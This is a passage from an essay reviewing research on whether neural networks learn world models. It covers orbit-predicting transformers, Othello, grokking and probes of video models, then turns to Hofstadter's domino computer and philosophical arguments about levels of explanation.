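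For comparison, the researchers ran the same search on the predictions of a simple program that had access to the true state. For each new case, this program looked up the two most similar cases among its examples. The search recovered Newton's law from all five of the program's samples, so the examples were good enough for a learner that used the right variables.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, which may overstate the variety of laws. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and when no short formula fits well, small differences between samples can easily change which one fits best. The results are good evidence that the predictions followed no simple law, but weaker evidence that the network switched between several laws.

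The comparison was also a little unfair to the transformer, which received only positions, while the simple program received the masses too. A planet's mass hardly affects its path, for the same reason that heavy and light stones fall equally fast, so the transformer could hardly infer the mass from the orbit. The researchers tried to compensate by adding two known forces from each test system to the training examples. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose paths do reveal those masses, and got F ∝ m₁/eʳ. This force correctly grows with one of the masses and weakens with distance, but it weakens far too quickly. The test on our own solar system avoids the problem of unknown masses because the researchers rescaled the forces within each orbit so that the masses made no difference. The network still failed that test.

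They ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt mentioned a planet and a sun but did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the answers were poor, although the models could state Newton's law when asked. Someone who suspected that gravity was involved could have solved the problem quickly. The masses stay the same within one system, so the force is k/r² for some constant k. One known value is enough to calculate k, and the other nine can confirm it. Newer models may well do better, but the test illustrates that a model can state a law and still not apply it to a problem that doesn't mention it.

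### Same state, same answer

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on a planet's state. For a more general test, Vafa and colleagues devised the *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. Most people shown 2, 4, 6 continue with 8, although any other number would fit some rule. The probe examines what a network does when it has to learn something new from little data. Despite its name, it does not read the network's internal activity.

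On the line of five positions, the researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled move sequences and then asked it to label new ones. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels, starting each time from the same trained network, and calculated two scores. If m_D(x) is the label that the network gives to sequence x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and φ(x) is the state in which x ends, the scores are based on

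- same state, same answer: P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))
- different state, different answer: 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

where P stands for probability. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, left, right" both end at position 2, so a network that thinks in terms of positions should always give them the same label. A sequence that ends at position 3 should often get a different one. Both scores are necessary, since a network that gave every sequence the same label would do perfectly on the first and fail the second. The researchers rescaled them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

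They compared transformers with several other types of network, including the LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. "Before" and "after" refer to the initial training on moves.

| Network | Line, same state | Line, different state | Othello, same state | Othello, different state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, before | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
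| Transformer, after | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, before | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, after | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

After training, both networks always gave a legal move on the line the highest probability, but the LSTM came much closer to treating the line as five positions. Part of the difference may be that an LSTM has to compress past moves into its running memory, whereas a transformer has access to the whole list. The networks did better on lines of two or three positions.

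The Othello results are more surprising because the trained transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, yet training on 20 million games left its first score unchanged and lowered its second. Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason: the networks tend to group together boards that allow the same legal moves. The transformer's "different answer" score was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. On the line, too, it was worse at separating the three middle positions, which allow the same moves, than at separating the rest. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one.

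This is hard to reconcile with the interventions on Othello-GPT, which showed that the network's internal representation of the board affects its moves. Some of the paper's other results help explain the discrepancy. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to report which color had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network that had never trained on Othello. Training on moves had evidently taught it a lot about the board. Counting discs is also a more natural task than learning an arbitrary label for every board. A learner that assigns similar labels to similar boards, as a person might, will lose points on the second score. That doesn't explain the first score, which compares histories that lead to identical boards. The best reading may be that a network can represent the board accurately without organizing new learning around that representation.

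Harvard's *Does AI understand?* reports that Vafa judges understanding by whether a model reliably shows a stable world model that lets it reason in unfamiliar conditions. An earlier network of Vafa's gave correct directions around Manhattan 99% of the time, but the map implied by its routes included streets that don't exist and jumps across Central Park. The orbit network also did badly on the inductive bias probe, in which the researchers fine-tuned it on simple functions of the Newtonian state. It gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

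### Whether fine-tuning erases the physics

One objection to all these tests is that fine-tuning changes the network, so a bad result might not apply to the network as it was before the test. To check this, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment, but left the trained transformer unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from its activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's own processing had made the force much easier to read. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. For Jupiter it was about −0.9, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

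Internò and colleagues also found that, in the network's most altered neurons, the planet's speed and its distance from the star had become harder to read, while mass had not. They attribute this to the narrow range of the fine-tuning examples, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation is plausible for the test on our solar system, where all the planets share one Sun. It is less so for the test that produced the strange formulas, because its 9,000 systems had stars of many masses.

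Their result also falls short of Newton's law. When they ran symbolic regression on the probe's readings, the best formula was roughly 0.1/r² plus a leftover term made of sines. It did not contain the product of the masses. Two simpler candidates had no 1/r² term at all, and in one of them, F ≈ 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance. The experiment gives good reason to think the original network carried information about force. But a network can carry a number that rises and falls with the force along an orbit without representing how the force would change if the star were heavier.

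### A Keplerian network and a Newtonian one

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the original failure to the 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometers wide. A transformer treats bins as it treats words, so at the start of training, bin 3,500 is no more related to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbors, and Liu and colleagues found that the network released by Vafa's team had only partly learned this. The best linear reading of a coordinate from the network's codes for the bins had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit drawn on this internal map broke up into four fuzzy clouds. With distances this distorted, the network could hardly compute the 1/r² in the law of gravitation.

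Fewer bins gave a better map but coarser predictions. Vafa's team had tried feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, but found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that this happens because a network predicting many steps ahead builds each prediction on its earlier ones, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the star or flies off. They reduced this problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than bins for every size of training set they tried.

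Given 100 past positions, the improved network still encoded the orbit's ellipse more accurately than the forces used in Newton's approach. Linear probes recovered the ellipse's size, shape and orientation with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with only about 0.9. When the network received just two positions, the probes recovered the forces with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

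A little mathematics shows why two positions favor forces. If **r**(t) is the planet's position at time t, Δt is a short time step and **a** is the acceleration due to gravity, then

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. In a circular orbit of radius 1, with the units and time step of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues use, the planet moves from (1, 0) to (0.980, 0.199) in one step. In a straight line it would next reach (0.960, 0.397), but it reaches (0.921, 0.389). To predict that position from the previous two, the network has to find the difference between it and the straight-line position, which is the acceleration multiplied by 0.04. With 100 positions, it can instead fit a curve through them and extend it.

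The network with the longer context also predicted better, especially many steps ahead. An error in one of 100 points barely shifts a fitted ellipse, but in the example above, an error of 0.01 in one of two points can change the estimated speed by 5%, and that error carries into every later step. Judging the two networks by their predictions would therefore favor the Keplerian one, even though Newton's theory is deeper and unifies more.

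In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in networks that predict changes in a planet's position relative to its star. An addition that let the network compare how the bodies were moving cut its squared position error by about two thirds. But the predicted planets then drifted further from their original angular momentum, which stays constant along a real orbit.

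The label "Newtonian" overstates what Liu's two-position network learned. All its training orbits went around a star of the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and the experiment can't show whether the network could learn how the pull depends on mass. If the stars' masses varied, the network would need at least three positions, because two reveal the planet's velocity but not how strongly the star bends its path. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes reveal only implicit knowledge, since the network does not output an equation, and that researchers have to know in advance which quantity to look for.

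Even so, their experiment makes it hard to argue that transformers are incapable in principle of finding forces, though Vafa's team had not claimed this. Vafa told MIT that they were asking only whether models have made the leap from predictions to world models so far. Other changes to training also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports more compact representations when a transformer also learns to predict its own next internal state. Christou and colleagues kept the 7,000 bins and trained a network to report angular momentum as well as positions. Its average squared error in forecasting fell from 0.86 to 0.14, with an improvement in all five pairs of training runs. In a separate test, they fine-tuned networks on forces, as Vafa's team had. A network that used positions relative to the star and learned how its own record of each planet changes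 over time predicted the force directions more accurately. Agreement rose from 0.337 to 0.544, where 1 is perfect, which is still far from the law of gravitation.

These methods rely on people's hints about which quantities matter, which Newton did not have. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only a position and a velocity, and Christou and colleagues chose angular momentum because they knew that it is conserved.

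### From memorizing to a rule

The small network that adds numbers modulo 113 learned a general procedure that uses angles, though nobody programmed it to use them. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (113 × 113). In a typical version of the experiment, used in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), the network trains on about 3,830 pairs and is tested on the other 8,939. It first memorizes the training sums, then late in training abruptly begins to get new ones right, a change researchers call *grokking*. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

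*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between two circuits, one that memorizes answers and one that calculates them. Training penalizes large internal settings, so it favors whichever circuit can produce the right answers with smaller ones. A memorizing circuit needs larger settings as examples are added, while a circuit that calculates the rule does not, so with enough examples the network switches to the rule. This account predicts that a network that has found the rule will go back to memorizing if it continues training on a small enough set of examples, and experiments confirmed this.

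The rule develops more gradually than the test scores suggest. The original study, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), found that the calculating circuit grows during the long period when accuracy on new sums hardly changes. Accuracy then jumps when the network removes the memorized answers that were interfering with the circuit. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, similarly found that in a simpler type of network, much of the algorithm is already present while the network is still memorizing. Testing only the answers would have missed the partly formed rule, which is a reason to look inside the orbit networks as well as test how they generalize.

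*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier work in which networks learned quite different mechanisms under different training settings. The rule a network learns also has the divisor 113 built in, much as Liu's Newtonian network has a single star built in. A person who understood the procedure could immediately switch to remainders after division by 100, but the network would need new training.

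Addition and orbits differ most in what the training rewards. A network that only memorizes sums fails on new pairs of numbers, but one that fits ellipses to orbits can also predict the paths of planets it has never seen. In the simulations by Vafa's team, the planets did not pull on one another, so every path was an exact ellipse, and the team generated the paths by solving Kepler's equation. A network could therefore have predicted all of them perfectly with Kepler's laws alone, without the law of gravitation.

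Real planets pull on one another. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law to work out from small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that spot. If a network were trained on systems in which the planets noticeably disturb each other, fixed ellipses would give wrong predictions, and learning the forces could improve them.

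## Physical quantities inside video models

Video is a harder test of premise 2 than Othello or planets, and closer to the situation in which people learn about objects. Researchers who study Othello or planets know in advance which facts a network would have to track, but those who study video have no such list to start from. When a video shows a ball rolling behind a screen, the network receives only the colors of pixels, without labels for the ball, its leftward motion, or its continued existence while hidden.

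*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compares three common ways of training a video model, none of which explicitly teaches it about gravity or solid objects. VideoMAE learns to reconstruct the missing pixels of videos that are mostly hidden. V-JEPA also fills in hidden parts, but it predicts an internal summary of them instead of the pixels, so it doesn't need to get every leaf on a tree right. Both are *encoders*, which turn a video into internal activity and don't normally produce new videos. *Diffusion models* such as WAN and LTX-Video learn to remove noise from videos, and they make a new video by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps.

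### Possible and impossible events

Developmental psychologists study what babies expect by showing them impossible events, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and checking whether they look longer than usual. The IntPhys test set applies this idea to machines. In its impossible videos, objects disappear, change shape or jump to a new place. Each has a possible twin that differs only at one critical moment, so color and texture don't reveal which is which. IntPhys 2 is harder, with more realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that pass through one another. It groups clips in fours, two possible and two impossible. Punzo and colleagues count a group as correct only if both possible clips get higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six.

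A plausibility score can come from a probe or from the model's own prediction error, which researchers often treat as its "surprise". Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found that prediction error can be badly misleading, though it seems preferable because it needs no probe. They made videos of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a hole, then either stopping at the height of the platform or continuing to fall. The physically impossible videos are those in which the sphere stops over the hole or falls through the platform.

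V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both settings. Over the platform, the impossible event therefore produced less "surprise" than stopping, which was possible there. The error seems to have depended on how the sphere moved, regardless of what was underneath it. When the researchers chose a cutoff on separate scenes and labelled every clip with a higher error impossible, they wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips. The studies that follow mostly use probes, which have different problems.

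### A third of the way through the network

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained probes on every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE-v2. In V-JEPA 2's early layers, linear probes could barely distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos. About a third of the way through the network, their accuracy jumped from around 50% to between 85% and 95%. It peaked in the middle layers and then fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar transition, but the smaller versions did not reliably show one. Punzo and colleagues found broadly the same pattern on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2 got 16% of groups correct a quarter of the way through the network, which is about chance, and 54% three quarters of the way through.

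Joseph and colleagues call the region of the jump the "Physics Emergence Zone", though the name may be too specific. Probes for counting objects or classifying pictures showed no such jump, but a probe for detecting shuffled video frames did. The network may be starting to combine information across time at this depth, which is useful for more than physics.

To find out which quantities become readable, the researchers made 392 short videos of a ball rolling without friction, in eight directions and at seven speeds. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, while direction became reliably readable only in the zone. In a second set of videos, acceleration was readable as early as velocity. The researchers found no sign that the network works out acceleration by comparing successive velocities, which would require it to have the velocities first.

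If the network worked like the physics engine that some psychologists attribute to people, one would expect it to use a ball's direction to judge whether an event is possible. A ball that rolls left behind a screen should come out on the left. Joseph and colleagues therefore measured how far the activity patterns for direction overlap with those for plausibility. Two unrelated sets of patterns overlap a little by chance, and the expected amount is

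overlap = k/d,

where k is the number of independent patterns in one set and d is the number of dimensions in the layer. At layer 8 of the smallest V-JEPA 2, direction took up 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so chance alone would give 13.3%. The measured overlap was 12.9%. The researchers conclude that the network doesn't reuse direction as a physics engine would.

The measurement does not fully support this conclusion. Low overlap shows that the network stores two facts in different places, but the network could still compute one from the other. An ordinary physics engine, for example, stores a ball's velocity and a warning that two objects have merged as separate variables, even though it needs the velocity to compute the warning.

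Another of their experiments better supports independence. They blocked some of the network's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between parts of its input. Blocking links between nearby moments cut the plausibility probe's accuracy from 78% to 52%, while the R² for direction only fell from 0.97 to 0.83. Blocking links between image patches close together in space and time cut the R² for direction to 0.14 but left plausibility accuracy at 62%. In each case, one signal was mostly lost while the other at least partly survived, which would be surprising if the network always computed plausibility from direction.

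### Changing what the network represents

Joseph and colleagues also tried to change the ball's represented direction. When they pushed the activity along a single probe's direction, the result missed the target by more than 80 degrees on average, hardly better than picking an angle at random. When they adjusted dozens of independent patterns together, the error fell below half a degree. But V-JEPA 2's encoder produces no video, so they had to use a probe to read the result.

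Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, reports a similar intervention on physical plausibility. A linear probe on layer 5 of a 12-layer VideoMAE identified impossible IntPhys videos with 70% accuracy. Alam added the probe's weights, scaled to a standard length, to the activity at that layer. At a strength of +5, the probe classified all 72 test videos as impossible, and at −5 it classified them all as possible. Adding the same pattern after layer 5 had no effect.

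Alam concludes that the network's physical reasoning can be steered, but most of the result follows from the probe's formula. If **f** is the activity averaged over the video, the probe's score is **w**·**f** + b. Adding α**w**/‖**w**‖ to the activity therefore raises the score by α‖**w**‖, whatever the video shows. The same would happen with any linear probe, even one trained on random labels. Changes made after layer 5 could not have affected the score, because the probe's input comes from layer 5. The experiment changes the probe's score but doesn't test whether VideoMAE uses the pattern for anything.

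A video generator allows a better test because anyone can watch the result. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) describes an experiment on three video diffusion models, each started from noise that would normally produce a ball rolling left. The researchers pushed each model's internal activity in the direction that a probe associated with rolling right. In all three models, this could make the ball roll right instead. As a control, they also pushed the activity towards "left", which should not reverse the ball's motion. This is good evidence that the models use their internal representation of the ball's direction to make the video. However, the experiment covers only left and right, the simplest property for which the researchers found a usable pattern.

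### Discrete boards and continuous scenes

Changing one disc on Othello-GPT's board took a single addition at each layer, while changing a ball's direction in V-JEPA 2 took dozens of coordinated adjustments. The networks differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the continuous scene caused this difference. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) made a fairer comparison by training the same kind of transformer on Othello and on Rayworld, a small continuous world they created.

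In Rayworld, two discs move across a flat area at constant velocity. A fixed observer views them along a fan of 128 rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the nearest disc it hits, so a frame is a line of 128 pixels. The frame doesn't include distances, but a nearer disc covers more rays. Linear probes on the trained model recovered the discs' positions and velocities with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.31 from the frames themselves.

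The researchers then moved a disc in the true simulation, tried to make the same change inside the network, and checked its next predicted frame. They scored each attempt from −1, if the changed part of the prediction still matched the original world, to +1, if it matched the altered one. One method pushed the network's activity along the linear probe's directions. Another replaced the activity at one layer with the output of a small network trained to translate the simulation's state into activity.

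| Training world | Push along probe | Overwrite activity |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello without flipping | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, exact positions | −0.10 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays, 14 position categories | +0.51 | +0.91 |

In Rayworld, the probes could be used to read the discs' exact positions but not to change them. The network seems to shift the recent frames along and gradually turn them into the next one, and Brodjian and colleagues think it never forms a map of where the discs are. They argue that overwriting the activity works because it inserts a half-finished picture of the next frame. Sorting the positions into categories helped, especially when the categories followed what the observer could see.

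The intervention also failed in a version of Othello without flipping, so we can't simply conclude that networks track discrete states and not continuous ones. In that version, a given square always gets the same color, so the network can predict legal moves perfectly by recording which squares are full, without representing color separately. Training on prediction favors keeping only the distinctions that affect the network's predictions, and those may be fewer than the facts in the simulation.

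If this explanation is right, pushing along the linear probe should work better when the positions matter more. To test this, the researchers used a version with eight rays, changed the viewpoint from frame to frame, and made the network settle its internal activity before it learned the next viewpoint, so a shifted copy of the last picture was no longer enough. The score for pushing along the probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55. Real films often have moving cameras, so large video models may benefit more from representing objects than the basic Rayworld network does.

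These results make it hard to apply the narrow definition of a world model, which requires a record of objects. The definition allows a continuous state, such as a planet's, but a network might predict a scene well by working on images, without keeping a separate record for each object. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's information about direction is spread over patches across the frame rather than stored at the ball's location. In scenes with several objects, their linear probes explained at most about a third of the variation in any one object's velocity. There is therefore weaker evidence that the network tracks objects than that it registers motion.

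The spread-out code is a weaker argument against a physics engine, although Joseph and colleagues use it as one. They found that most neurons in the relevant layers respond to a preferred direction of motion, and that these preferences together cover all directions. They also point out that neurons in the primate visual cortex do the same. If such a code ruled out a physics engine, it would presumably rule one out in people too, and experiments with block towers would not be needed to settle the question.

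### Generators that encode more than they show

Video generators still often break the laws of physics. The Physics-IQ Verified test compares generated videos with recordings of what happened next. According to *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), the largest Cosmos 3 model, with 64 billion parameters, scored only 42.7 out of 100 when continuing from a single image. A generator might fail because it lacks the physical information or because it has the information but doesn't use it.

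In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for physical information in the video generators WAN, LTX-Video and CogVideoX. These models normally generate their own videos, so to find the activity that would correspond to a chosen video, the researchers ran the generating process backwards from that video to noise in 100 steps. They trained linear probes on the activity along the way. On IntPhys and a similar test, InfLevel, the probes distinguished possible from impossible videos with an average accuracy of 81.27% for WAN, compared with 71.36% for one version of V-JEPA 2. Other probes recovered a thrown ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting velocity with an R² of at least 0.88.

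As a control, Esmati and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the compressed video that each generator takes as input, and it scored 50%, the same as guessing. The compressed video does contain the information, since a decoder can turn it back into a film in which a viewer would see the object vanish. The generator's processing puts that information into a form that a simple probe can read.

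The comparison with V-JEPA 2 is less secure. Both averages include every layer, which lowers the score of a network whose early layers are close to chance. On a different set of paired videos, Punzo and colleagues found that LTX-Video and V-JEPA scored about the same with linear probes, but V-JEPA scored 95% and LTX-Video 83% with a probe that could follow changes over time. On IntPhys 2, every model Esmati and colleagues tested scored only about 55% to 68%. Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, found an even weaker signal when they used people's ratings of generated videos. Their best probe of CogVideoX's activity ranked a plausible video above an implausible one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

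It is also unclear how much the generators rely on this information. Probes read plausibility best at layer 22 of WAN's 30 layers, but when Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time, the generated videos became least plausible with noise at around layers 3 to 5. The layer where a probe works best therefore need not be the one that matters most to the output. This doesn't show that the physics is stored in the early layers, because noise added there also affects every later layer.

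*Proprio* (Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a gap. The study paired real videos with physically flawed ones from a generator, added noise to both, and measured how well the same generator could predict the noise to remove. The generator's error was lower for the real video in 82.2% of pairs. However, real and generated videos differ in more than physics, and the experiment with the falling sphere is a reason not to read too much into prediction error.

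Their next step partly addresses this worry. They used the error to choose among a generator's videos and to adjust its starting noise, without retraining it. This raised the score of a version of WAN on the original Physics-IQ test from 32.2 to 37.5, and people preferred the resulting videos for physical plausibility in about two thirds of comparisons. The generator evidently contained some information about physical plausibility that it doesn't normally use when making videos. The improvement was modest, though, so unused information probably explains only part of the failure.

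### What to make of the gap

Most model-based accounts of understanding require a system to use its representations, so they do not necessarily credit video generators with more understanding than their videos suggest. By that standard, a generator may understand the direction of a rolling ball, because changing its representation of that direction changes the video. The case is much weaker for understanding that an event is impossible. A generator never has to classify events as possible or impossible, and a probe trained on labelled examples may produce that classification itself by combining scattered clues.

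On an ability-based account of understanding, a generator that makes balls pass through walls lacks the ability to produce physically correct videos. It might still be able to distinguish correct physics from incorrect physics, so proponents of the account have to specify which ability matters. They also have to specify which system they are assessing, because Hassan and colleagues' generator performs better with a procedure that checks its work than it does alone. Being able to produce or recognize physically correct videos is also not the same as being able to answer what-if questions. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't require a model to predict exact motions or reason about how things would have gone otherwise.

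People show a similar gap in that they can recognize correct motion, such as that of a ball leaving a spiral tube, better than they can draw it. It would be unfair to deny that a generator understands anything about motion just because its videos are worse than its internal activity would allow.

Unlike a standard video generator, a person who has drawn a ball hanging in mid-air can look at the drawing, see that it is wrong and fix it. The generator removes noise until the video is finished and has no step for checking the result, so Hassan and colleagues had to add one.

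## The domino computer and the right level of description

The networks tested on boards, boxes, orbits and videos track states imperfectly at best, so those experiments can't show whether perfect tracking would amount to understanding. Gupta and Pruthi approach this question with a thought experiment about a computer made of dominoes, from a 2007 book by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

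Hofstadter's dominoes have springs that flip them upright shortly after they fall, so a row of them can carry one signal after another. Rows can split, join and run in loops, and with careful timing they can carry out a calculation. This network tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone stands 641 dominoes end to end in an "input stretch" and tips over the first domino of the network. Loops then check whether the number is divisible by 2, by 3, and so on. A signal runs down the "divisor stretch" if a loop finds a divisor, and down the "prime stretch" if none does.

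An observer who doesn't know what the network is for watches it process the number 641. Dominoes keep falling and resetting, but one in the divisor stretch never moves, and the observer asks why. One answer is that the domino before it never fell, and another is that 641 is prime.

### Two true answers

Hofstadter leaves the wiring open, so suppose the network has nine loops, one for each prime up to 23. These are enough for 641. If it were the product of two smaller numbers, one of them could be at most √641, or about 25.3, and at least one of the nine primes would divide it. Division leaves these remainders:

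| Divisor | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 641 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 20 |

None of them is zero, so no loop sends a signal and the domino stays up. With one more domino in the input stretch, the number is 642, which is even, and the domino falls. With another, it stays up again, because 643 is prime. But if someone replaced all the wooden dominoes with plastic ones that fell and rose at the same speed, the domino would still stay up for 641 and fall for 642.

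The answer about the neighboring domino is also correct, but it only raises the same question about that domino. An observer who kept asking would end up with a long list of dominoes that never fell and still wouldn't know why 643 has the same effect as 641 when 642 doesn't.

### What a perfect tracker would lack

Gupta and Pruthi's argument has four steps:

- A world model of the network records which dominoes are standing and how each one knocks over the next.
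- A system with only this model can explain the standing domino only by citing other dominoes.
- A person who understands the network knows that the domino stays up because 641 is prime.
- No amount of tracking dominoes can supply that reason.

If all of this is right, understanding the network doesn't consist in tracking its objects, states and transitions, and premise 1 is false.

Tracing backwards from a single event through the dominoes alone gives only a chain of neighbors, but a perfect tracker can also run forwards from any starting arrangement. It would predict that an input of 642 knocks the domino down, and it would also predict the effects of damage. For example, 649 is 11 × 59, so only the loop for 11 finds a divisor. If someone took a domino out of that loop, the tracker would correctly predict that an input of 649 leaves the divisor stretch standing. Woodward's account ties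 understanding to answering what-if questions, and the tracker could answer any single one about the network, which an orrery can't do for the solar system.

The tracker would have more trouble with a general question, such as which inputs leave the domino standing. It could run every number from 100 to 800 and list the 114 that do, but it need not contain anything that represents what those numbers have in common. A person who knows what the network does can say immediately that every even number in that range makes the domino fall. Some predictions would still take the person some work. Finding out that 787 is prime takes nine divisions, but that is much less work than following a process in which at least 787 dominoes fall.

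The tracker's record also doesn't show what determines the outcome. Going from 641 to 642 adds one domino and reverses the outcome, while going from 641 to 643 adds two and leaves it the same. The concept of a prime number groups 641 with 643 and separates both from 642, but nothing in a list of domino positions does this.

A mathematician could get from domino states to primality, since she would at once recognize a list that begins with 101, 103, 107, 109 and 113. The claim that no amount of tracking can supply the reason is therefore too strong if it rules this out. But the mathematician would be adding knowledge of primes and an interest in what the numbers share. Without such knowledge, even complete data may not help much. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied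 the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. The methods failed to recover its meaningful high-level properties, even though the researchers could observe every part of it and its engineers had given it a modular design.

The person's explanation depends more on the dominoes than it seems to. Suppose someone enters 841, which is 29 × 29. The network has no loop for 29, so it finds no divisor, and the domino stays up although 841 isn't prime. A perfect tracker would predict this, while someone who knew only that the network tests for primes would get it wrong. The domino stays up whenever none of the nine primes it tests divides the input. "641 is prime" is a good explanation because, for 641, having none of those divisors is equivalent to being prime.

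A person who understood the network well would know what it is supposed to compute, how its loops do that, and therefore where it goes wrong. The tracker would predict what happens with 841 but have no basis for calling it a mistake. So Gupta and Pruthi are right that tracking dominoes leaves something out, but adding the concept of primality wouldn't be enough, because a person also has to see how the dominoes and the arithmetic are connected.

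### Square pegs and irrelevant detail

A *level of description* is how much detail a description of a system includes. A domino computer, for example, can be described domino by domino or by the calculation the dominoes carry out. Philosophers have long argued over whether a less detailed description can explain something better than a complete, detailed one. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known example. A board has a round hole 1 inch in diameter and a square hole 1 inch on a side. A rigid cube 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one.

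The sizes and shapes explain why. The diagonal of the cube's face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is too long for a 1-inch circle. Putnam argued that a description of every molecule in the peg and the board would hide this. Haug reports in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details* that Putnam thought a good explanation brings out the "relevant structural features" of the situation. These would be the same whether the peg were made of molecules or of some continuous rigid material.

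Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that an explanation can tell people more than they want to know and still explain. The peg's molecules affect whether it fits through the square hole, even though other molecules could have done the same job, so citing them is not a mistake in the way that citing its green color would be. Similarly, researchers who know that smoking causes cancer still learn something by finding out which ingredients of the smoke are responsible, even if different cigarettes contain different ones. The details may also matter for treatment. Sober concludes that science values both breadth and depth, and that choosing between them is a matter of taste.

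If Sober is right, Gupta and Pruthi can't say that "641 is prime" is objectively the better explanation. Someone repairing the network might well prefer the other one, since if the domino stayed up with 642 in the input stretch, they would find the fault by tracing the signal from neighbor to neighbor. But this doesn't answer the objection to premise 1. If both explanations are good, a system that has only one of them is missing part of what there is to understand. Sober suggests that an ideally complete explanation might include the coarse account, the fine one and how they are connected, which is also what a person needs to know to explain the mistake with 841.

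Sober criticizes the argument that coarse explanations are better because they cover many different materials. Haug defends coarse explanations without relying on that argument. If a very loud utterance of the word "shatter" breaks a wine glass, the pitch and intensity of the sound explain the break, and the meaning of the word is irrelevant. Leaving out the meaning improves the explanation even if the explanation then covers no more cases. By the same reasoning, even if the network could be built only from wood, the grain of the wood would still be irrelevant to why the domino stays standing when the input is 641.

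### Real patterns

One might suspect that only the dominoes are real and that primality is just in the observer's mind. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) proposes a test for this kind of suspicion. It counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, even if nobody has found that description.

Primality meets Dennett's criterion because one short sentence about primes can replace a 701-entry record of what the domino does for every input from 100 to 800. The criterion resembles Wilkenfeld's idea that understanding is compression, but it concerns what there is to understand. The dominoes' behavior, and the predictions of any perfect tracker, would contain the pattern whether or not the tracker represented it.

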